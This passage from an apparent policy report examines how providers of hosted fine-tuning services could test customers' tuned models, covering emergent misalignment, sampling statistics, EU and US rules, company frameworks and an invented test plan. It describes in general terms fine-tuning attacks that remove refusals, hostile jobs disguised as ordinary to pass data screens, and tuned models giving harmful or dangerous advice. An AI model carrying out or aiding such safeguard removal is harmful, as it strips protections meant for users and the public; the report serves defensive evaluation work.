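Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several sets of human data, including insecure functions from real software and poor answers to math questions. Once they excluded incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Bad human data was only slightly worse than good data, and not consistently. But incoherence could also be dangerous. When a user asked how to put out a pan of burning oil, a model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested flour, which can catch fire. The incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 updates, and it decreased when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human answers before training.

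Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found human text less harmful in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training models on web documents about villains, domination and similar themes did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training them on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* collected the highest-rated and lowest-rated human answers to the same chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Fine-tuning on either set caused broad misalignment, though the low-rated answers caused more. If even well-rated answers do this, factual error can't be the whole cause. Format may also contribute. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that switching the same content between coding-task and advice-request formats could sharply reduce misalignment.

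For an ordinary customer, the source of the training data may matter as much as its accuracy. A company that trains a model on thousands of AI-written examples, without noticing that many are wrong, may be at greater risk than one that trains on its employees' imperfect old emails.

### Sampling real jobs

Fine-tuning on public datasets can show which kinds of damage are possible, but measuring how common they are requires a sample of real customer jobs. The host has to draw that sample because it has the records.

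The sample should come from models that customers have deployed, because many jobs produce trial versions that nobody uses. It should also be recent. Since July 2026, OpenAI has accepted jobs only from organizations that recently used a fine-tuned model, so a sample from 2024 would include many experimenters who have since left. The host should sample customers first, then take one model from each. Otherwise, a company that retrains its model every week could fill the sample with near-copies.

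A simple random sample might contain almost no jobs of the rarer kinds. A stratified sample avoids this by dividing jobs into groups by use, method and settings, then drawing a set number from each group. The host weights each group's failure rate p by the group's share w of all jobs:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose a host has 10,000 deployed models, each from a different customer, and tests 300 of them:

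| Group | Models | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and extraction | 6,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Summarization | 2,500 | 60 | 0 |
| Chat | 1,200 | 80 | 4 |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | 300 | 60 | 6 |

Ten of the 300 tested models (3.3%) failed. Most failures were in small groups, so weighting each group by its share of all models gives a lower estimate of 0.12 × 5% + 0.03 × 10% = 0.9%, or about 90 models. The host could also weight models by the number of requests they answer, because a failure in a model like Indeed's, which wrote millions of messages a month, matters more than one in a tool with ten users.

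The host should compare each fine-tuned model with its base model on general harmful requests, harmful requests in the customer's field and language, and innocent questions that might reveal emergent misalignment. It should test with the customer's instructions and serving settings. Google Cloud, for example, suggests turning a tuned model's step-by-step thinking off or as low as possible, so a test with full thinking would measure a setup customers don't use.

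The number of questions also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared runs of one job with different learning-rate schedules, scoring each run from 0 to 100 for alignment. Some gaps between runs went against the usual link between training loss and misalignment. The largest of these was over 14 points with 24 harmful prompts, but only 1.5 with 320.

Testing a deployed model several times shows how that model behaves, and retraining it with new seeds shows whether the customer's result was due to luck. A wider sample of jobs gives a better estimate of the average score. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between jobs and 3 points between reruns of the same job. Testing 300 jobs once each then gives an average with a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.0 for training 100 jobs three times each. The host should therefore spend most of its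 budget on more jobs and save reruns for models close to the failure threshold.

Privacy limits who can do this work. A host could have software label each dataset by use, run the tests on its own servers, and give the provider only the number of failures in each group. It should merge very small groups, since a count for "Korean telecom chat" might identify the customer. If its contracts don't allow even this, the host can ask customers for permission, perhaps in return for a discount, but those who agree may not be typical.

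Another option is to replace private datasets with artificial ones of the same size, format and subject, but this could make a real job look more or less dangerous than it is. In the experiments on human data, artificial examples caused emergent misalignment where human documents did not, while answers rewritten by GPT-4o caused less incoherence than the human originals.

### What 300 clean jobs can show

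Now suppose that the host draws 300 jobs completely at random and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

When a sample of jobs has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of jobs sampled gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 300 jobs, that limit is 1%, so a service with 10,000 jobs could still have 100 damaged models in use.

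The bound is looser for any one group. Sixty clean reinforcement fine-tuning jobs would show only that fewer than about 5% of such jobs fail. The bound also assumes that the test catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound for the whole service doubles to 2%. And if the 300 jobs come from 30 customers who each ran ten nearly identical ones, the host learns about as much as it would from 30 jobs, and the bound rises to almost 10%.

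A sample of this size can easily miss rare, severe jobs. In the hypothetical service described at the start, one job in 1,000 used the settings that scored 80. A random sample of 300 jobs would include at least one such job only about 26% of the time.

The host would need about 3,000 clean jobs to lower the bound to 0.1%. It would be simpler to add the most informative questions to the release check, which already covers every finished model, and reserve the sample for tests that cost too much to run on all of them.

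## What laws, codes and company policies ask providers to test

None of the main laws and codes for advanced AI tells providers to search for the worst permitted fine-tuning job or to sample typical ones. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. It mentions fine-tuning attacks but lets providers decide which jobs to test and how many.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to belong to this class. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks they find. They can comply by following a voluntary code, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers these duties.

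Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). So far the office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies. It expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

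Appendix 3.2 of the code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit what a model can do, and lists fine-tuning as one of them. At a minimum, evaluators must match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenarios and the context in which people are expected to use the model.

On a hosted service, the person who might misuse fine-tuning is a customer, or someone using a stolen account, who works within the permitted range. The code doesn't specify this person's skill or budget, but it defines outside attackers who might steal a model's weights as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A provider has to make its own assumptions about a malicious fine-tuning customer, as OpenAI did when it assumed that attackers on gpt-oss would have a computing budget in the millions.

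The expected use context also points toward ordinary customers, though less clearly. The appendix gives tools and scaffolding (the software around a model) as examples of what to match, but doesn't mention the data customers train on. It also counts existing uses of similar models only if the provider knows about them. A provider whose models run on another company's cloud may know very little about how customers tune them, so a narrow reading would require less of the providers with the least information.

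The code's glossary fills part of this gap. It counts models "fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model. In risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A customer's model that has lost its refusals could fall into the group with few or no safeguards, and a popular customer chatbot could count as a version in wide use. The provider still has to judge which versions contribute enough to the risk to need testing.

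### How robust the safeguards must be

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. How robust they must be depends partly on how the provider releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, trained refusals offer little protection. On a hosted service, the provider can also count data screening, release checks, filters and customer vetting as safeguards. The measure's examples of safeguards include access for vetted users and filtering of requests and answers, but not caps on epochs, learning rates or adapter size.

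Appendix 3.3 then requires providers to test the safeguards they count on. How thoroughly they must test each one depends on how much their case for safety relies on it. Suppose provider A's base model stays below the company's danger threshold even without refusals and with good tools. A's fine-tuning limits hardly affect its case, so a light test of them may be enough. Provider B's model crosses the threshold once its refusals are gone. B's case depends on blocking harmful fine-tuning jobs or limiting what the resulting models can do, so B has to attack those defenses thoroughly. If another company runs the service, B also needs that company's cooperation to test any release check B can't access.

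The appendix also covers how likely a safeguard is to become less effective, so a provider that relies on a host's cap should allow for the host raising it. Measure 4.1 similarly requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and people getting around the safeguards.

These rules leave so much room for judgment that one signatory could follow them by running 20 jobs on a single dataset and another by running 1,500 jobs on 20 datasets. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found the same latitude in biology, where evaluations are hard to compare across providers because methods and baselines differ. It also found that evaluations have concentrated on standard public access and covered other arrangements, such as programs for trusted users, less consistently. Evaluators could also easily overlook fine-tuning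 by invited customers, which Microsoft offers for GPT-5.

### When a provider must reassess

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the versions offered and compare the risks when safeguards are in place with those of the fully elicited model. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. For a hosted service, one such condition might be a fine-tuning cap set higher than the values the provider tested.

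Measure 7.6 requires an update when there are reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. Its examples include material changes in how people use the model and in the model's capabilities or behavior through further post-training (training after the main run). If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change.

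Read literally, this measure could apply to every customer's fine-tuning job, since each one is further post-training. That would make hosted fine-tuning impossible, because the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and a fine-tuning job takes minutes or hours. A more workable reading applies the measure to changes in the service, such as opening a new base model to fine-tuning, adding reinforcement fine-tuning or removing a data screen. Each of these could undermine the original explanation, while fine-tuning a support chatbot for one customer normally would not. The code doesn't explicitly adopt either reading.

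Measure 1.2 also requires providers to run short automated tests between full assessments, at trigger points they choose. These can depend on who has access to the model and what they can do with it, so a provider could make every increase in a fine-tuning cap a trigger point. For its most capable models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

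The code also lets providers do less work on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. A customer's model could qualify, with the base model as the reference, only if it scores no higher on short capability tests, apart from minor differences, and has no known change in its safeguards that could materially raise the risk. A release check limited to Microsoft's four harm categories can't establish either point.

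Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, into compliance. This later deadline applies to many of the models that customers can tune today, including every model on OpenAI's public fine-tuning list. OpenAI plans to end its fine-tuning service before the deadline, but Microsoft has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 to run until October 2027. The later deadline does not apply to GPT-5, because OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025.

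### What counts as foreseeable

The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so how much a provider has to test depends on what it can reasonably foresee.

In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a careful person would have expected that kind of harm, not whether they would have predicted its details. Under this test, a fine-tuning provider would not need to have imagined the particular dataset. After the ten-example attacks of 2023, a provider that permits such jobs can foresee that someone will try a similar attack. It can also foresee that customers will run jobs in sequence or use an uncapped setting to get around a capped one, because its service accepts those requests.

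A provider that knows the range of fine-tuning it permits can foresee more harms than a developer that releases weights, but it cannot foresee the result of every dataset in that range. Few people would have predicted emergent misalignment, for example. Now that researchers have published results on it, providers would find it harder to call it unforeseeable.

A harm can also be foreseeable but very unlikely. The code requires providers to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers, and sets no probability below which they can ignore a harm. A provider that knows only how bad the worst permitted fine-tuning job would be must still estimate how likely it is.

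### The one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer can take on some of the provider's duties by significantly altering a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' practical indicator of such a change is training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

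Customers often can't find out how much computing power that was. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines also give an approximate formula for the computing power that training takes:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Providers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so suppose that the base model has 100 billion weights. A customer fills a 1 GB file, which holds about 250 million tokens, and trains for 5 epochs:

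6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (250 × 10⁶) × 5 = 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations

The threshold is over 4,000 times as high. The table applies the formula to the same base model with other amounts of training.

| Job | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold ÷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples of 500 tokens, 5 epochs | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | about 220 million |
| 1 GB file, 5 epochs | 1.25 billion | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | about 4,400 |
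| 1 GB file, 50 epochs | 12.5 billion | 7.5 × 10²¹ | about 440 |
| 25 GB file, 20 epochs | 125 billion | 7.5 × 10²² | about 44 |

The last row uses the caps that Together AI published in May 2026. Even that job would fall well short of the threshold, and very few customers would pay for it. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing power than the formula gives, because the service doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

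For reinforcement fine-tuning, price gives a better estimate of computation than file size. Microsoft pauses such a job at $5,000, which would buy 2,500 hours on H100 chips at $2 an hour. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as in one of the Commission's examples, the job would use about 4.5 × 10²¹ operations. The threshold is about 750 times as high, so a customer who resumed the job would need to spend several million dollars to cross it.

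So a customer of a hosted service will almost never become a provider by this measure. The European Commission intends this, and expects customers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the rule also applies only to outside parties. When the original provider trains its model further, the result is still the same model, however much computing power the training uses.

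The computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much it weakens a model's safeguards. The ten-example job in the table uses about 1/50,000 of the computing power of the full-file job, yet a job like it removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The Commission calls its threshold indicative, so it could still decide that a small job had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* concludes that it is still unclear in practice when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

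### Who has to test a customer's model

If the customer has no duty to test the model as a provider, the original provider seems the natural one to test it. The Commission gives some support for this by justifying the threshold partly on the basis that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. That suggests the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, though the Commission doesn't draw this conclusion in its guidelines.

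A footnote to the guidelines is more relevant to hosted services. It suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or someone else has modified a model, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API" (an API is the interface through which customers' software uses the service). When OpenAI fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers and keeps the weights, this factor favors treating OpenAI as having modified the model. The customer's model would then be another version of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's duty to assess risks throughout the model's life would cover it. But the customer chose the data and purpose, and the Commission decides such questions case by case.

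The footnote is harder to apply when Microsoft or AWS hosts the model, because the host controls the weights, the customer chooses the data, and the provider may see neither. Hosting alone does not make a company the model's provider. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. The example doesn't cover a host that also trains the model for its customers. CADE reports that a later AI Office document links responsibility to how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the result. That might give such a host a larger share of the responsibility.

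Contracts could settle much of this. The code encourages providers to cooperate with licensees and with companies that modify their models, including by agreeing to share information. A provider's contract could require its host to run an agreed set of tests, report the number of failures, give notice before raising a cap, and let the provider submit test jobs. The host could do all of this without handing over customers' data.

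A customer can also have duties because of the product it builds. For example, software that assesses people's creditworthiness generally counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act, whether or not its maker is also a model provider. But the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those rules could require the maker of a tuned credit-risk assistant to test it for unfair lending, but they would not require that company to test what other customers could do with the same base model.

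### American law and guidance

American state law requires companies to disclose their methods but lets them choose the tests. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks.

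SB 53 covers fine-tuning services, because it defines deploying a model to include making it available to others for modification. A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. But the law lets large developers decide when a modification is substantial, as long as their frameworks explain how they decide. A company could count opening a fine-tuning service as a substantial modification, or decide that customers' fine-tuning jobs never count as one. The law defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", so it raises the same question about foreseeability as the AI Act.

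New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was more specific than California's SB 53. It required a procedure for testing whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely.

NIST, the US standards agency, issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse, *NIST AI 800-1*, in January 2025. The draft treats fine-tuning as one way that malicious users can get around safeguards. The guidance gives evaluators a reason to include fine-tuning attacks in their tests, but it is voluntary.

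California came close to adopting a much clearer rule. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to explain how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the tuned copy would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep it from causing critical harm. The 1 GB job above would have used a 40,000th of that number of operations, so responsibility would have stayed with the base model's developer. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost without considering whether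 companies used them in high-risk settings.

### Company frameworks

Because the laws leave so much to developers, what companies test depends largely on their own frameworks. They revise these often, so the comparison here is between particular versions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires evaluators to approximate what the attackers in its threat model could get out of a model. They use a version that rarely refuses, the strongest settings and the best available tools. The effort depends on how much access outsiders will have. For example, the framework calls for fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, as the company did with gpt-oss. A hosted fine-tuning service gives customers less access than released weights but more than ordinary use, and the example doesn't specify how much fine-tuning evaluators should do for such a service.

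The same framework does list enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date and so may require a new one. This is more specific than Measure 7.6 of the EU code, which mentions further post-training but not the decision to offer it to customers.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* started from a more demanding assumption, that attackers might steal the weights. It required evaluators to test models without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Someone with stolen weights can do everything a hosted customer can and more, so a model that passes this test with a realistic amount of fine-tuning should also be safe to offer for customer fine-tuning. Anthropic substantially rewrote the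 policy in February 2026, so the 2025 text is not a guide to its current commitments.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was less explicit. Evaluators were to add scaffolding and other enhancements so that their tests reflected the systems people were likely to build with the model. Customer fine-tuning could count as such an enhancement, but the framework didn't require evaluators to imitate it. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of running new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which meant general progress in the technique, not what customers did with Google's service.

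In these versions, all three companies focused on what a model could be made to do. None committed to testing a sample of customers' tuned models or to publishing how often those models lost their safeguards. OpenAI may get that information internally from its release check.

### Approval of changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers a model for approving a range of modifications in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an approved device. This requirement is a poor fit for machine learning software, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

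FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, including the results that the new version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, a plan might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on images from new brands of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. Detecting tumors would be a new use and would need a separate application.

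A hosted fine-tuning service similarly has limits on what customers can change and a release check that tests each resulting model. A provider could write these down as a plan, with the evidence for each limit, and commit to a new assessment before allowing changes outside the limits.

The comparison fails mainly because a fine-tuning service's customers, rather than the provider, choose the training data. The provider may never see that data, and a few customers may be trying to defeat the safeguards. A device manufacturer chooses its own training data and wants the retrained device to work. The FDA also expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which is much narrower than permission to train on any dataset that passes a screen.

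The fracture software also has one intended use, so a fixed set of X-rays can show whether retraining has made it worse. A language model has no comparable test, because one customer may want it to summarize articles and another to assess loans. A provider could get closer to the FDA's approach by offering narrower services. For example, it might approve fine-tuning only for sorting support requests into a fixed list of categories, and block any other output when the model is in use. Even a model trained on harmful data could then return only a category name.

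## Whether to test the worst permitted job or the typical one

Laws and codes mostly let providers choose which jobs to test, so a provider with a limited budget has to divide it between searching for the worst permitted job and sampling typical ones. Most published arguments about how thoroughly to test concern released weights or ordinary access to a model, not hosted fine-tuning, so the arguments below were constructed for this report unless a source is named.

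### The case for the worst permitted job

If one fine-tuning job in 10,000 produces a dangerous model, a random sample of a few hundred jobs will almost certainly miss it, but a hostile customer who knows how to set up that job can choose it every time.

Testing only harmless jobs could mislead a provider, as results from Hossain and colleagues show. They took the worst harm score from each attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These scores averaged 0.35 for training on harmless text and 0.85 for malicious attacks, with a maximum of 0.88. A defense called CRL lowered the harmless average to 0.26 but left the malicious average at 0.85. A provider that tested only harmless jobs would have seen the harm score fall by about a quarter and missed that the defense did almost nothing against attackers. The malicious average is nearly as high as the maximum, which suggests an attacker would not have to search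 long for a method that works.

A single severe failure can also outweigh many mild ones. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its magnitude. Suppose 100 customers' models each cause $1,000 of harm, for a total of $100,000. One hostile job with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $1 billion disaster adds $1 million in expected harm. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the job adds only $10,000, which is less than the ordinary damage. The argument for testing the worst permitted job is therefore strong for biological weapons but weak for rude chatbots, and it requires at least a rough estimate of probability.

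A provider that runs its own fine-tuning service sets the limits and earns money from the jobs it permits. It could refuse any of them, so it is more responsible for the worst one than a developer is for everything people do with downloaded weights. This argument is weaker when another company sets the limits, although the provider still decides whether to offer its models through that company.

### Objections to testing the worst job

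One objection is that nobody can find the true maximum. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point to stop. Even Wallace and colleagues, whose study of gpt-oss has "worst-case" in its title, assumed a limited budget. They also left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from the threshold.

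A provider doesn't need to know the worst permitted job's exact score to make a decision, because one job over the danger threshold is enough to fail the service. If a search finds no such job, the provider can claim only that a search of that size found no job scoring above a certain level.

Another objection is that testing the worst permitted job may exaggerate what real customers can do. Google DeepMind considers putting more effort into an evaluation than an attacker would "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources for improving safety. NIST warns that cheap early tests can suggest dangers that more realistic tests don't confirm.

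How much a test of the worst permitted job overstates the danger depends on the harm. Removing refusals takes so little skill and money that a test can hardly exaggerate the risk. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 updates, and they often worked at least as well as attacks that changed only the prompt. A provider can therefore use such a test as a cautious estimate of what people could get from the model without fine-tuning it. But few customers could match the resources OpenAI used to raise gpt-oss's skill in biology, so a test on that scale could greatly overstate the danger from a hosted service.

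The cost of testing might also lead a provider to close its service. Some customers would then move to open-weight models, where nobody screens their data, so the total risk might not fall. At $120 per job, the staged search of 220 jobs described earlier costs $26,400. A service that sells 10,000 jobs a year at that price takes in $1.2 million, so the search would cost about 2% of its revenue. A service that sells 200 jobs a year takes in $24,000, which is less than the search costs. The objection is sound for a service that small, and its provider would do better to offer fewer options than to test many that hardly anyone uses.

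### The case for typical jobs

Far more people use models tuned by ordinary customers than models tuned by hostile ones. Fraser and colleagues call the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning a critical failure because such fine-tuning is so widespread, and they think most well-meaning developers don't know about the loss. Stanford HAI gives the example of a customer who tunes a model for a school app without realizing that the training has removed its safeguards. It recommends warning customers that the base model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

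Testing typical jobs also helps the provider improve the service, for example by showing which default settings do the most damage and which customers need a warning. A worst-case test for weapons help wouldn't reveal that loan assistants had begun to justify unfair decisions.

A sample of jobs misses rare hostile ones. A larger sample helps only a little, because hostile customers can change their methods after the provider takes it. They can also make their jobs look ordinary. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 examples made by rewriting the prompts in a common instruction dataset. The answers remain harmless, but the rewriting makes them differ more from what the model would have said before training. A provider that sorted jobs by reading their data could easily count such a job as typical.

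A sample also goes out of date as the mix of jobs changes. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployed models, 5% of chat models and 10% of reinforcement-tuned models failed, and the overall rate was 0.9%. If chat grew from 12% to 40% of all models and classification shrank by the same amount, the overall rate would rise to 0.40 × 5% + 0.03 × 10% = 2.3%, even though no type of job had become more dangerous. The provider can correct for this by applying the old failure rates to the new shares, but only for types of job that the old sample included.

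The result can even depend on which safety test the provider picks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a Llama model trained on grade-school math gave harmful answers much less often than its base model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. A provider that used only one of these tests could conclude that ordinary math training made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on the test.

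### An attacker with a stated budget

A provider can look for the worst job that a realistic attacker could find with a given amount of money, time and skill, rather than the worst one that anyone could run. Several sources favor something close to this. Google DeepMind describes the aim of elicitation as matching the effort of a motivated bad actor. The EU code requires evaluators to match the relevant misuse actors. NIST advises comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and compensating for any gap.

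Readers learn little from a provider's choice of test target unless the provider also states its testing budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 75% for linking its testing effort to attackers' resources, but noted that the framework could give more detail on those resources and on how much computing power the evaluators used for fine-tuning.

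*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gives its simulated attackers a fixed computing budget and separates the computing power they use to improve an agent before an attack from what they use during it. On a hosted service, the first goes to fine-tuning jobs and the second to requests to the fine-tuned model. The distinction matters because an attacker can reuse an improved model on many targets.

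The most detailed proposal is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers who are more skilled than this novice try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how much time they spend getting around the safeguards. The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

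risk = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The average is over attackers, who persist for different lengths of time. The model's contribution is this risk minus the risk that would exist without the model.

Clymer and colleagues wrote about safeguards on an ordinary AI assistant, but a made-up example shows how fine-tuning could change such an estimate. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success causes $100 million of damage, and each month of useful work with the model adds one percentage point to the chance of success. Half the attackers give up after one month and half after four. For simplicity, no one succeeds without the model.

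| Situation | Useful months | Average chance of success | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 or 4 | 2.5% | $25 million |
| Each useful month takes three more months of evasion | 0.25 or 1 | 0.625% | $6.25 million |
| One week to get a harmful tuned model, then no evasion | 0.75 or 3.75 | 2.25% | $22.5 million |

With ordinary access, the attacker has to get around the safeguards repeatedly, but with a tuned model that no longer refuses, the attacker has to do so only once, unless filters still block the model's answers. In this example, the fine-tuning service removes most of the benefit of the safeguards.

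Money is also a weak constraint on removing refusals. The ten-example attack cost $0.20 in 2023, and at that price $30,000 would pay for 150,000 jobs. Time and access to accounts matter much more. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of account bans separately. Their main testers keep their accounts, but whenever the developer would have banned them, the time it takes to get a new account is added to their total. Another team works out how long that is.

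The budget an attack needs also depends on the circumstances. Wallace and colleagues point out that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A budget can become obsolete when somebody publishes a working method, because later attackers don't have to discover it themselves. A provider that uses this target should therefore assume that attackers know every published attack.

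### A weighted mix of ordinary and hostile jobs

A provider could also combine both kinds of job in one estimate of expected harm:

expected harm = (damaged ordinary models × harm from each) + (deployed hostile models × harm from each)

This target is constructed, but it follows from NIST's definition of risk. It also fits the EU code, which, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists both the number of end users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as possible sources of risk.

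Suppose a service has 90 damaged ordinary models that each do 1 unit of harm, and six hostile models that each do 50. The total harm is 90 + 300 = 390 units, and the hostile models account for 77% of it. If hostile customers were a tenth as common, the expected harm from their models would fall to 30 units, and the ordinary models would account for 75% of the total. The provider rarely knows how many hostile customers it has, so it should calculate each group's share of the harm for several plausible numbers.

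The estimate can help a provider divide its testing budget, but it is a poor pass mark. Halving the ordinary damage would lower the estimate by 45 units, nearly enough to offset one more hostile model, yet few people would accept a greater chance of a weapons attack in exchange for chatbots that are less rude. It seems better to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

### A test plan for an invented service

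Suppose a provider runs its own service with one base model, 2,000 customers and 6,000 deployed fine-tuned models. It offers supervised training with adapters up to rank 16 and at most 5 epochs per job. Customers can run jobs in sequence. The service screens data and checks finished models before release.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting with a clear statement of what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. This provider sets two requirements:

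- A novice with $30,000 and three months must not be able to get a model that gives dangerous help with biological weapons or hacking.
- Fewer than 2% of customers may have a deployed model that is clearly less safe than the base model in ordinary use.

Testing for weapons and hacking risks involves searching for the worst permitted job, because one failure could be catastrophic. Testing for hateful answers, bad advice on self-harm, unfair treatment and emergent misalignment involves sampling typical jobs, because the main concern is how many people these problems affect.

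The provider removes the base model's refusals, attaches good tools and tests it, using three jobs with different seeds. The tests are scored from 0 to 100, and the provider considers a score of 50 dangerous. NIST suggests a larger safety margin for more severe or less certain risks, so the provider sets its limit at 35 for biology and 40 for hacking. The model scores 24 in biology and 44 in hacking.

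For biology, fine-tuning would have to add 11 points to reach the limit, so the provider searches for a job that adds that much. It first tries 12 datasets with 5 combinations of settings each (60 jobs). It then tries the worst 3 datasets with 20 more combinations each (60 jobs), repeats the worst 5 jobs with 4 new seeds each (20 jobs), and runs 20 two-job sequences (40 jobs). After retesting, the highest score is 31, so the service passes. It would pass even if the data screening failed.

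For hacking, the model is already over the limit once its refusals are gone, so searching for a worse job would not change the result. Safety depends on whether an attacker can get such a model past the checks and then use it. Four testers each get 20 working days and up to 50 jobs. Because they have less time than an attacker, the provider gives them the datasets that removed refusals most effectively. A tester succeeds by deploying a model that scores above 40 with the service's filters on.

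To test for ordinary harms, the provider picks 500 customers at random and tests one deployed model from each, using at least two general safety tests and questions from the customer's field. The service passes if no more than four models fail. Four failures in 500 is a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.8%, which supports a limit of 2%. Testing only 150 models and allowing no failures would support the same limit, but a service with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then fail more than half the time. With 500 models and four failures allowed, it passes about nine times in ten. The provider also retrains up to 20 borderline models with three new seeds each, to see how much chance affected their results.

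| Part of the plan | Jobs | Cost at $120 per job |
|---|---|---|
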